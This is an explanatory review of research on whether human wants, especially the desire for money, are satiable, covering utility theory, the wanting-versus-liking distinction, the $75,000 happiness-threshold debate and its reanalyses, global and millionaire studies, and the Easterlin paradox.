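# Empirical evidence on whether human wants are satiable

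## What it would mean for human wants to be satiable

A want is satiable if there is some amount beyond which a person wants no more. Hunger is an everyday example, since people stop eating once they have had enough food. Economists, psychologists and moral philosophers have long asked whether wants in general are satiable, including the want for money, which people use to satisfy many of their other wants.

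Introductory economics courses usually assume that human wants cannot be satiated. OpenStax's *What Is Economics, and Why Is It Important?* defines scarcity as human wants exceeding what is available, and attributes it to limited resources and wants that "seem to be virtually infinite". Flat World Knowledge, another textbook publisher, calls wants unlimited without that qualification. The psychologist Paul Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, quotes similar lines from other leading textbooks and complains that they come with no evidence, or with anecdotes such as the car owner who soon wants a better car. A journal editor and economics professor who rejected Bain's own research on the subject wrote to him that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small".

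Bain takes that reply as proof of dishonesty. A milder reading is that economists treat unlimited wants as a convenient approximation, which needs to hold only over the incomes people actually have. Scarcity doesn't require unlimited wants. OpenStax's own definition requires only that people want more than there is, as a family with one room does even if they would be content forever with three.

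John Maynard Keynes argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that some human needs can be fully met. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may well have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living (economists now speak of positional goods, whose value to an owner depends on what others have). Keynes expected living standards in the "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and thought absolute needs might be met soon enough for people to work only fifteen hours a week.

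Keynes counted absolute needs as satisfied once we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". This test is weaker than it looks. A lawyer who refuses Saturday work to be with her children passes it, even though she could still use the fee, because the fee now matters less to her than the time with them. Keynes also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself, so someone with all she wants for her own use may still want much more to give away.

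### Satiation, diminishing value and a ceiling

Debates about satiability often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. Economists call the value a person gets from something utility. Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit adds less value than the one before, though it may always add some. Bounded utility means that total value can never exceed a fixed limit, even if more is always slightly better. Satiation means that beyond some point, more adds nothing, so the person wants no more.

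The table follows three imaginary people as their resources grow from 1 unit to 1,000. All of them start from a value of zero.

| Resources | Value that peaks | Value that nears a ceiling | Value that follows a logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | −3.00 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

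(With c for resources, the formulas are 1 − (log₁₀ c − 1)², 1 − 1/c, and the natural logarithm of c.)

All three columns show diminishing marginal utility from the start, but only the person whose value peaks reaches satiation. At 10 units she has all she wants, and anything more is a burden. If she can leave the surplus unused, her value stays at 1.00. The person whose value approaches a ceiling has 99 percent of the value she could ever have at 100 units, but she would still accept another unit if it were free. For the person whose value follows a logarithm, each tenfold increase in units adds 2.30. Her total has no upper limit, although it takes ten billion units to reach 23.

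In the rows up to 10, the peaking and ceiling columns never differ by more than 0.10. Evidence about people of modest means is therefore little help in telling which curve they are on. The larger differences appear at levels of wealth where there are few people to study.

Whether wants are satiable also depends on the resource. People can quickly have enough bread, but it is harder to have enough money because money buys whatever is still missing, including things nobody has yet invented. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) accordingly define insatiability as new wants always emerging to replace satisfied ones, so a person could satisfy each want in turn and still be insatiable.

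### The standard formula and its ceiling

Economists commonly describe the value of consumption with one family of curves:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), with u(c) = log c when η = 1.

Here c is consumption as a multiple of some starting level, and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by one percent. The value of one more unit, which is the slope of the curve, is c^(−η). Doubling a person's income halves the value of her next dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

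Whether utility has a ceiling depends on the sign of the exponent 1 − η. When η is above 1, the exponent is negative, so c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as c grows, and utility approaches a ceiling of −1/(1 − η), or 1/(η − 1). The ceiling is 1 when η is 2 (the ceiling column in the table), 2 when η is 1.5, and 10 when η is 1.1. When η is below 1, the exponent is positive and utility grows without limit. When η is exactly 1, utility is logarithmic and also grows without limit, but slowly. In *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2019) put η for the United Kingdom at about 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1.

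The height of the ceiling on utility means nothing alone, because it depends on where one sets zero. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) adds a constant to the formula, which moves the ceiling without removing it. A person's distance from the ceiling is more informative. At a hundred times the starting level, a person whose η is 2 has 99 percent of all the value that growth could bring her. With an η of 1.5 the figure is 90 percent, and with 1.1 it is about 37 percent. Someone with bounded utility can therefore still have most of the possible gain ahead of her at any income that now exists.

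The formula also rules out satiation, because its slope, c^(−η), is above zero at every level of consumption, whatever the value of η. An economist who fits it to data can learn how fast the value of extra money falls and whether the fitted curve has a ceiling, but not whether people at some point want no more.

Jones's model shows how much can depend on η. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction, figures he made up for illustration. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the best policy is to run the technology for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With η = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk of extinction. Marginal utility diminishes in both cases, and the result depends more on how fast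 it falls than on whether utility has a ceiling. An η just above 1 also implies a ceiling, yet the best policy would be close to the one for logarithmic utility.

### Feelings, stated wants and behaviour

Researchers cannot measure a person's utility curve directly, so they ask people how they feel, ask them what they want, or watch what they do. Each method measures something different.

Reported well-being is the closest measure of what money does for people. But if it stopped rising above some income, that would show only that more money no longer made people feel better, and they might still want more.

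Asking people about their wants addresses satiation directly. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life, and found that only a minority had unlimited wants. In their later analysis of American survey data, about a third of respondents reported no unfulfilled economic wants. But respondents give up nothing by answering one way or another, and their answers depend on how well they can imagine what a very large sum would buy.

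Behaviour avoids that weakness, since people give up leisure to work and current spending to save. But the same action can have many different motives. A millionaire who keeps working may want more goods, enjoy the job, want to outdo a rival, or plan to leave everything to a hospital.

So the three can disagree even when everyone is honest. Killingsworth (2024), in *The Price of Happiness*, separates decision utility, the calculations that describe people's choices, from experienced utility, how things turn out for them. His example is Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 proposal that value rises with the logarithm of wealth, which was meant to explain why people refuse to stake their savings on a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed that the theory of choice that grew out of this proposal fails to predict how people gamble. Yet Killingsworth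 finds that the logarithm fits reported happiness very closely.

People can also be wrong about their own motives. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, after happy faces than after neutral ones, and did all three less after angry ones. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

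### Wanting without liking

Psychologists have a more specific reason to expect that desire and satisfaction can change independently. Since the late 1980s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain produces the pull towards a reward and the pleasure of getting it through partly separate mechanisms. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Early experiments destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward, but when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do, which suggested that they still liked sugar. When experimenters instead stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats worked harder for food but showed no more pleasure in eating it.

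There is similar evidence in humans. Up to 45 percent of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients crave far more L-Dopa, a drug that boosts dopamine, than their doctors prescribe, but do not necessarily like it more than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and level.

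Berridge puts this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire, which is the considered wish for something a person expects to be good. The urge usually strengthens the wish but can also oppose it, as when an addict who sincerely wants to quit still reaches for the drug. Textbook wants include both kinds, and "want" is used the same way here, to mean a desire for something, whether or not getting it makes the person happier.

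Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, disputes how deep this split is, calling it an "apparent" dissociation. On his theory, genes specify certain things as rewards, and that specification explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on getting it. Evolution would have had little reason to build the two separately. Rolls does accept that cues can trigger a learned approach to rewards under dopamine's control, and that this contributes to addiction, so the dispute is partly over how far such cases extend beyond addiction.

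Whether human wants in general are satiable is an open question. The clearest evidence comes from drugs, brain lesions and medication, and it may not apply to ordinary wants, such as a salaried worker's wish for a bigger kitchen. It does establish that a desire can persist, and even grow, when satisfying it brings no additional pleasure. Robinson and Berridge note that people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, crave food constantly, and their brains react strongly to the sight of it even after a meal. People normally stop eating because the body has a signal for enough, but the desire for money has no obvious equivalent of that signal.

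### Experienced well-being, life evaluation and log income

Most research on money and happiness uses two kinds of self-report. Experienced well-being is how people feel from moment to moment or day to day. Life evaluation is how they rate their life as a whole, for example on a ladder from 0 to 10. A parent of a newborn may have a miserable week and still rate her life a nine. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *Does Money Buy Happiness?*, stress that the two "measure different things", and the OECD's (2025) guidelines treat them as separate components of subjective well-being, alongside a sense of meaning and purpose.

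Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, signalled people's phones at random moments and asked "How do you feel right now?", with a sliding scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". To measure life evaluation, he asked how satisfied they were with their life overall. The scale matters as much as the wording, because if a survey allows only yes or no to a question about feeling happy, someone who already says yes can't report feeling happier. The results can then level off even when feelings do not. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), a study of 33 European countries, suggests that such measurement problems may partly explain why earlier research found weak links between income and emotions.

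Researchers usually plot these answers against log income, a scale on which each doubling of income is an equal step. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year counts the same as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If happiness rises in a straight line on this scale, then, as Killingsworth explains, a 10 percent raise goes with the same gain in happiness at any income, while each extra dollar brings less than the last. Each further step up the line takes twice as many dollars as the one before.

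Taken literally, the line also implies that happiness has no ceiling, which the data can't establish. Killingsworth's incomes run from $10,000 to somewhat over $500,000, about a fiftyfold range and fewer than six doublings. Over that range, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a curve with an η of 1.1, which does have a ceiling. Halfway along, counting in doublings, happiness has made 50 percent of its total gain under the logarithm and about 55 percent under the other curve. Killingsworth reports correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between log income and the average happiness of income groups, which are compatible with either curve.

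## The $75,000 happiness threshold and its revision

The claim that money stops buying happiness at about $75,000 a year comes from a 2010 analysis of American survey data by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. If it were true, the desire for more money as a way to feel better from day to day would be satiable, at an income that about a third of American households already had. Kahneman later revised the claim with Matthew Killingsworth, whose data had contradicted it. Their revision has critics, and some other data sets still show well-being levelling off.

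### The plateau in the Gallup survey

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) drew on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup poll of 1,000 US residents a day during 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had experienced various feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers on happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling or laughter into a measure of positive feelings, and the answers on worry and sadness into a measure they called blue affect. Respondents also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10.

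Gallup recorded incomes in bands, so Kahneman and Deaton tested for satiation by comparing neighbouring bands. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 were 0.8 percentage points more likely to report positive feelings than those with $60,000 to $90,000, and 1.3 points less likely to report worry or sadness. People above $120,000 did not do significantly better on either measure than those in the band below. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that feelings stop improving somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, because if they were still improving within the $90,000 to $120,000 band, people above it should have done better than people in it. The figure of $75,000 is the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 band.

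This evidence is stronger for worry and sadness than for happiness. Levels of worry and sadness were practically the same in the top two income bands, but positive feelings were 0.35 points more common in the top band, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance.

Life evaluation showed no satiation. It rose by about 0.23 points on the ladder from the $60,000–$90,000 income bracket to the $90,000–$120,000 bracket, and by the same amount again above $120,000. Kahneman and Deaton therefore concluded that high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness. They suggested that beyond $75,000, more money may no longer help people do what matters most for their feelings, such as spending time with people they like or avoiding pain. Alternatively, the pleasures it buys may have drawbacks that cancel them out.

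Kahneman and Deaton claimed satiation in the strict sense, meaning that above about $75,000 a year, higher income was associated with no further improvement in emotional well-being. They warned that a straight line in log income can look like a plateau when plotted against dollars, but the plateau they found appeared on both scales.

### A straight line in smartphone reports

Killingsworth's 2021 study found no plateau. It used 1,725,994 phone reports from 33,391 employed US adults. He split the sample at $80,000, the top of the income band that contained $75,000, and fitted a separate line to each part. The slope of well-being against log income was 0.109 below the split and 0.110 above it. (If happiness is taken as a measure of utility, a straight line in log income means an η of 1.)

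Killingsworth's study asked people dozens of times how they felt at that moment, while the Gallup poll asked them to remember the day before. Killingsworth thought the answer scale was the most likely reason for the different result. In earlier studies with yes/no questions, more than 70 percent of responses from even the poorest people were at the highest possible level of positive feelings, as were well over 80 percent of those from richer people. On Killingsworth's sliding scale, only 5.5 percent of reports were at the top, and in every income group fewer than one person in 200 averaged the maximum.

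He also asked some participants about twelve specific feelings. People with higher incomes reported more of all five positive ones, such as confidence and interest, and less of all seven negative ones, such as fear and boredom. Income was more strongly linked to negative feelings below $80,000 and to positive feelings above it. This is consistent with people using money first to remove sources of misery and later to add enjoyment.

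The study's weak point is its sample, which was not representative of Americans and had a median age of 33. Killingsworth's main defence is that participants' life satisfaction rose with log income just as it does in representative surveys, and that a biased sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line by accident. That argument is fair for incomes where he had many participants. It is weaker at the top, because only 1.2 percent of the sample, or about 400 people, reported more than $500,000 a year, and he had to treat them as one group.

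*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey, and a replication in a large German survey, that found no relationship at all between income and daily happiness. So the choice of survey and measure can affect whether happiness appears to rise with income, as well as where it plateaus.

Killingsworth's data also suggest some reasons why richer people might feel better. People's sense of control over their lives accounted statistically for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness, and trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38 percent (the two overlap). High earners were more likely to feel short of time, which slightly offset the link. Extra income stops helping with bills fairly quickly, but it may keep giving people more control. If control is what matters, that might help explain why happiness kept rising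 with income.

### The joint reanalysis

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement together in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) started by assuming that both earlier results were sound. They accepted the phone reports as the better measure of average happiness but expected to find the Gallup plateau somewhere in the phone data. They hypothesized that only an unhappy minority stops getting happier as income rises.

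The yes/no questions had a ceiling effect, which was the reason for looking there. People with high incomes in the Gallup data scored on average 89 percent of the maximum for positive feelings. Such questions can identify the few unhappy people, but they can't distinguish the content from the delighted. The joint paper compares them to a test of mental functioning that nearly every healthy patient passes. The number of failed questions indicates how severe a patient's dementia is, but the test can't measure differences among healthy people. On this view, Kahneman and Deaton had found that unhappiness stops falling above a certain income, and mistakenly described this as a plateau in happiness.

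To test the hypothesis, the researchers divided the phone sample at an income of $100,000 and looked for the bend there. They chose that figure because the $90,000 upper limit in the Gallup data was $97,000 after adjusting for inflation.

They then used quantile regression, which describes how a chosen position in a distribution changes, whereas ordinary regression describes how the average changes. In effect, it finds the person at each income who is happier than exactly 15 percent of people with that income, then fits a line through those people's happiness levels. The researchers did the same for other positions and compared the slopes below and above $100,000. The slopes for the lower part of the distribution were as follows, in points on a 100-point happiness scale for each equal step in log income.

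| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles, the slope above $100,000 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the 30th percentile, the slope is nearly the same above and below $100,000. The size of the affected group fits quite well with the Gallup data, in which 11 percent of high earners' answers reported no positive feelings and 19 percent reported worry or sadness.

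At the 85th percentile of happiness, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which the researchers had not expected. A ceiling effect would have produced the opposite, since very happy people have the least room left on the scale. This acceleration roughly cancels out the flattening among the least happy people, which is partly why Killingsworth had found a straight line when he looked at averages.

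Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the miseries that remain above an income of $100,000 may be ones money can't relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. This would be a limited kind of satiation, in which more money stops reducing some people's suffering but continues to add to other people's enjoyment.

### How much happier richer people are

The differences in happiness between income levels are small. In the phone data, the correlation between a person's log income and average happiness is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between people. Median happiness is about five points higher, out of 100, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. According to the joint paper, a fourfold difference in income in the Gallup data mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

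Happiness still rises with income, though, even if the relationship is weak. Going from $15,000 to $250,000 takes about four doublings, so each doubling is associated with a little over one point out of 100. If that pattern continued, more money would always make some difference, even if it were usually too small to notice. Life evaluation seems to respond more strongly. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Layard, 2026) finds that across individuals worldwide, doubling income raises life evaluation by 0.3 points out of 10, or three points out of 100.

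Neither measure can show whether well-being has a ceiling, because both use answer scales with a maximum score. A person who scores 70 out of 100 can gain at most 30 points. At the rate in the phone data, that gain would take about 24 doublings of income, which would make it roughly 20 million times as high. The trend line would pass the highest real incomes long before that point, and anything beyond them would be extrapolation.

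### Criticism of the reanalysis

Two replies in 2024 questioned the plateau among unhappy people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the Gallup study rather than estimating it from the phone data. The researchers also fitted separate lines below and above the threshold without requiring them to meet. At the 15th percentile, fitted happiness jumps upward at exactly $100,000 and only then goes flat. Nobody has proposed a reason for such a jump, and the joint paper does not mention it.

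Arslan refitted the models with lines that had to meet, and found no significant change in slope at any percentile the joint paper discusses. When he let the curve take any smooth shape, it kept rising past $100,000 at the 15th percentile and became very uncertain above $200,000, where there were few people. At the lower percentiles, curved models predicted data left out of the fitting slightly better than straight lines did, but by less than the margin of error. He had to use each person's average because Killingsworth had not released the individual reports.

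His results remove most of the evidence for a plateau at $100,000, but they do not show that unhappy people keep getting happier as their income rises above $200,000. They do not change the average trend. Arslan also notes that the study measured household income before tax. Because tax rates rise with income, a flattening could partly reflect people keeping a smaller share of each raise.

Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to how the joint paper interprets its slopes, even if the slopes are right. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers write that the suffering of "the unhappy group" diminishes as income rises to $100,000 but hardly at all beyond it. Their data come from different people at different incomes, and their analysis adjusts for nothing else about them. Depression, for instance, might lower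 both a person's income and her mood. They state in one sentence that their results are only associations, but Rohrer and Wenz reply that such disclaimers do little when the question is whether money makes people happier.

Rohrer and Wenz have a further objection that would apply even to an experiment. Quantile regression tracks a position in the happiness ranking, not a group of people, and different people may occupy that position at different incomes. Suppose a higher income frees some unhappy people from debt, while the demanding job that pays it ruins other people's marriages. The 15th percentile could stay the same even though money had changed the lives of almost everyone near it. Concluding that money does nothing for unhappy people therefore requires assuming that income does not systematically change who is happier than whom. They think this assumption implausible, because money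 solves some people's problems much better than others'.

### Satiation points around the world

The largest study to report satiation used Gallup's worldwide poll, with over 1.7 million respondents. In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018) fitted flexible curves and looked for the income at which each stopped rising. Globally, they put satiation at $95,000 for life evaluation and between $60,000 and $75,000 for daily feelings. Unlike Kahneman and Deaton, they found that life evaluation levelled off as well.

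The regional figures vary a great deal. All of them are in dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

| Region | Satiation in life evaluation | People above it | Share of regional sample | Satiation in positive feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $35,000 | 1,486 | 1.1% | $30,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $40,000 | 686 | 0.3% | $35,000 |
| Eastern Europe and the Balkans | $45,000 | 1,754 | 1.0% | $35,000 |
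| Southeast Asia | $70,000 | 602 | 0.9% | No rise with income |
| Western Europe and Scandinavia | $100,000 | 4,465 | 2.5% | $50,000 |
| Northern America | $105,000 | 1,828 | 10.0% | $65,000 |
| East Asia | $110,000 | 964 | 1.3% | $60,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | $115,000 | 2,236 | 1.1% | $110,000 |
| Australia and New Zealand | $125,000 | 267 | 1.9% | $50,000 |

Satiation tends to occur at higher incomes in richer regions. If it came from meeting a fixed set of human needs, the income required should be roughly the same everywhere. Jebb and colleagues take the regional difference as a sign that material desires grow alongside needs. If so, people's satiation points might rise as their countries get richer, and a region's current figure would be a poor guide to how much its people would eventually want.

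The figures also understate the income needed by households of more than one person, because the researchers divided each household's income by the square root of its size to reflect the savings from living together. A satiation point of $105,000 in Northern America therefore means a household income of about $148,000 for a couple and $210,000 for a family of four. Kahneman and Deaton did not adjust for household size when they found life evaluation still rising above $120,000, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

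Most of the estimates depend on very few people. Only about 1 percent of the global sample had incomes above the satiation point for life evaluation. In several regions, people with incomes above this point rated their lives lower than the curve predicted for people at this point. The gap in East Asia was 0.43 points out of 10, but this estimate is based on 964 people with unusually high incomes, who may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

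Some of the estimates also changed a lot when the researchers changed the method. For negative feelings in Western Europe, they estimated satiation at $95,000 with their first curve and $50,000 with a less flexible one. They preferred the second because the first seemed to follow random variation in the data, which is a reasonable judgement call. When they included estimates of missing incomes, the figure for men's life evaluation fell from $90,000 to $35,000, and the one for Australia and New Zealand fell from $125,000 to $65,000. They left those estimated incomes out of the main results. The global figure for life evaluation barely changed in these checks.

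The plateaus in daily feelings also have a problem, because the worldwide poll used the same kind of yes/no questions as the American one. In Northern America, the score for positive feelings was already 0.88 out of 1 at the satiation point, which left little room for it to rise. The life evaluation results can't be explained this way, because the ladder has eleven steps and the average at the global satiation point was 7.6.

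### Curves fitted by machine learning

Researchers usually choose a curve's general shape before fitting it, and that choice can determine whether they find a plateau. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using algorithms that assume no particular shape. They mainly studied life satisfaction, using surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2010 and 2018.

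Their algorithms build decision trees, which repeatedly divide people into groups, such as those above and below an income of £40,000, and predict the average life satisfaction of each final group. One algorithm, the random forest, averages the predictions of a thousand trees. The other, gradient boosting, adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Over most of the income range, both algorithms reproduced the familiar linear relationship between life satisfaction and log income. But life satisfaction stopped rising at about €50,000 a year in Germany and £40,000 in the United Kingdom, after adjustment for household size. Oparina and colleagues found no satiation in the American data. That result is little evidence about high incomes, because the survey put everyone at or above $100,000 into a single band.

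The European result is harder to dismiss than the early plateaus in yes/no answers. The samples are nationally representative, the satisfaction scales have seven or eleven points, and the analysis did not assume a bend in advance. But the curves hold constant the other variables in the model, including health, working hours and home ownership. If money makes people more satisfied partly by letting them buy a house or work less, this removes some of its effect. Decision trees also predict a single value for each group, so they tend to produce flat stretches where high earners are scarce, whether or not the real relationship is flat.

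It is also unclear why satisfaction would level off at £40,000 in the United Kingdom but continue to rise to at least $100,000 in the United States. Household size explains part of the gap. The rest might come from real differences between the countries, perhaps in what people have to pay for privately, or just from differences between the surveys.

### Millionaires and the very rich

Most of these studies include too few rich people to show much about them. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth said he strongly suspected that happiness would keep rising for a while beyond $500,000 a year, where his good data ended.

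Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared 33,269 people from his American sample with two groups of wealthy people whom other researchers had surveyed. One group was 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million, and the other was 2,129 millionaires from a study published in 2018. The wealthy groups had answered questions only about life satisfaction, so the comparison does not cover moment-to-moment feelings.

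The wealthy were much more satisfied than everyone else. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that low-income people averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, while the wealthiest groups came close to 6. The Independent's *Money can really buy you happiness, especially if you’re a billionaire* gives an average of about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. The gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people. Killingsworth takes this as evidence that middle-income people are far from the peak of the curve.

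Data on the millionaires themselves make that conclusion less secure. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) found that satisfaction hardly varied with wealth among the 2,129 millionaires. Average satisfaction out of 7 was 5.79 for those worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million, 5.81 for those worth $3 million to $7.9 million, 5.97 for those worth $8 million to $14.9 million, and 5.84 for those worth $15 million or more.

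In Killingsworth's American sample, life satisfaction rises by roughly a quarter of a point each time income doubles. If doubling wealth had the same effect, the richest millionaires in his larger wealthy sample should have scored more than half a point above the least rich, but the difference was only 0.05 points. The large gap that Killingsworth reports is between his samples.

One explanation is that having a million dollars or so makes people secure in a way that a high salary doesn't, and that further millions add little. Satisfaction would then level off rather than keep rising with the logarithm of wealth. But the groups also differ in ways unrelated to money. The millionaires were mostly men, typically aged 45 to 54, and lived in 17 countries, with only a quarter of them in the United States. Country mattered much more for their satisfaction than wealth did. Those in China and Japan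 were considerably less satisfied than Americans with similar fortunes, and those in Saudi Arabia were more satisfied. Over a third reported personal incomes below $50,000, so by income alone many of them would have fallen in the lower half of Killingsworth's American sample.

The evidence from the Forbes group is limited because it included only 49 people and Killingsworth compared them with Americans surveyed about a generation later. The original researchers compared them with people on average incomes from the same areas and found the rich modestly happier.

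These comparisons count against the idea that life satisfaction peaks at a middle income and then falls, since only a very large bias could reverse a gap of more than a point. But they can't show that wealth caused the satisfaction. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that happier people go on to earn more. They also found that millionaires who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited it or married into it, though that difference could come from earning the money or from the kind of person who earns a fortune. Lottery wins are better evidence on cause and effect because they happen by chance.

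Donnelly and colleagues asked a second sample, of 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, how much more wealth would make them happier. Of those who had not already rated their happiness 10 out of 10, 37 percent said that no increase would move them up one point. About 48 percent thought that doubling their wealth, or less, would be enough, and the remaining 15 percent said they would need five or ten times as much. The researchers then asked the less happy people in these last two groups how much wealth they would need to reach 10, and more than half chose five or ten times their current wealth.

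The answers were similar at every level of wealth. People with over $10 million were about as likely as people with $1 million to say that doubling their wealth would raise their happiness by a point. One would expect this if people thought happiness rose with the logarithm of wealth. But their forecasts look too optimistic. People worth over $10 million had at least five times the wealth of those worth less than $2 million, yet their average happiness was only 0.22 points higher (8.03 versus 7.81 out of 10).

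Even these answers do not show how many millionaires had all the money they wanted. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, "no increase" could mean that a respondent was content, or that no realistic sum would help. A respondent could also give that answer while wanting more money for reasons other than her own happiness.

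## National income and average happiness

Richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness often does not rise as the country gets richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox, after Richard Easterlin, who described it in 1974. One possible explanation is that people in growing economies already have enough, but there are several others, and researchers still disagree about whether the paradox exists.

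Easterlin's first evidence on happiness over time came from the United States. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Easterlin (1974)*, pollsters asked roughly 29,000 Americans between 1946 and 1970 whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. Scored as 3, 2 and 1, their answers averaged 2.40. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *The Easterlin Paradox* that happiness rose for some years and then declined. Easterlin saw "little indication of any net trend up or down".

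In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) found much the same in a longer series from the US General Social Survey, which has included a similar question since 1972. By 2006, real GDP per person (the country's output divided by its population, adjusted for inflation) had risen by 93 percent, while average happiness had fallen by 0.035 standard deviations, a change too small to distinguish from zero. If happiness had risen with income as it does in comparisons between people or countries, about another 10 percent of Americans would have been "very happy" by 2006.

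Stevenson and Wolfers suggest that inequality explains much of the gap. From 1972 to 2005, household income grew by 59 percent in the top fifth of the population but by only 15 to 20 percent in each of the bottom three fifths. If happiness follows log income, growth that goes mostly to the rich adds little to average happiness. They calculate that the growth should have increased average happiness about as much as a 19 percent raise for everyone, or by 0.07 standard deviations. That is far less than the 0.26 implied by GDP growth, but still above 0.02, the top of the confidence interval for the actual change.

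### Slopes between and within countries

Stevenson and Wolfers argued more broadly that earlier researchers had too little data to detect a link between growth and happiness, and mistook their failure to find one for evidence that none existed. They therefore compared the size of the link in different settings, using the slope of well-being against log income. A slope of 0.4 means that doubling income is associated with a gain in well-being of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much well-being varies among people in one country.

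In Gallup's 2006 world poll, the slope of average happiness against national income was 0.42 across 131 countries. The slope between richer and poorer people within a country averaged 0.38, and was closer to 0.3 when the countries were pooled. If people cared only about how their income compared with their compatriots', the slope between countries should have been close to zero.

The estimates over time were less certain. In the World Values Survey, a set of national surveys repeated since 1981, happiness moved in the same direction as GDP in 62 of 89 cases, but life satisfaction did so in only 46 of 90. Stevenson and Wolfers attributed the second result partly to interviewers in later rounds asking about household finances just before life satisfaction, which may have lowered people's answers. After allowing for differences between rounds, they found slopes around 0.4, but they called these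 estimates fragile and sensitive to a few unusual countries, such as South Korea and Ireland.

They also re-examined Japan, which had been the most striking example of the paradox because its economy grew about fivefold between 1958 and 1987 with no apparent gain in happiness. In 1964, the Japanese government changed the top answer in its survey from one meaning roughly that the respondent was generally satisfied, though not in countless ways, to "Completely satisfied". The share choosing the top answer fell from 18.3 to 4.4 percent. Within each period that used the same question, satisfaction rose while the economy was growing fast. Adjusting for the changes in the question gave a slope of 0.24.

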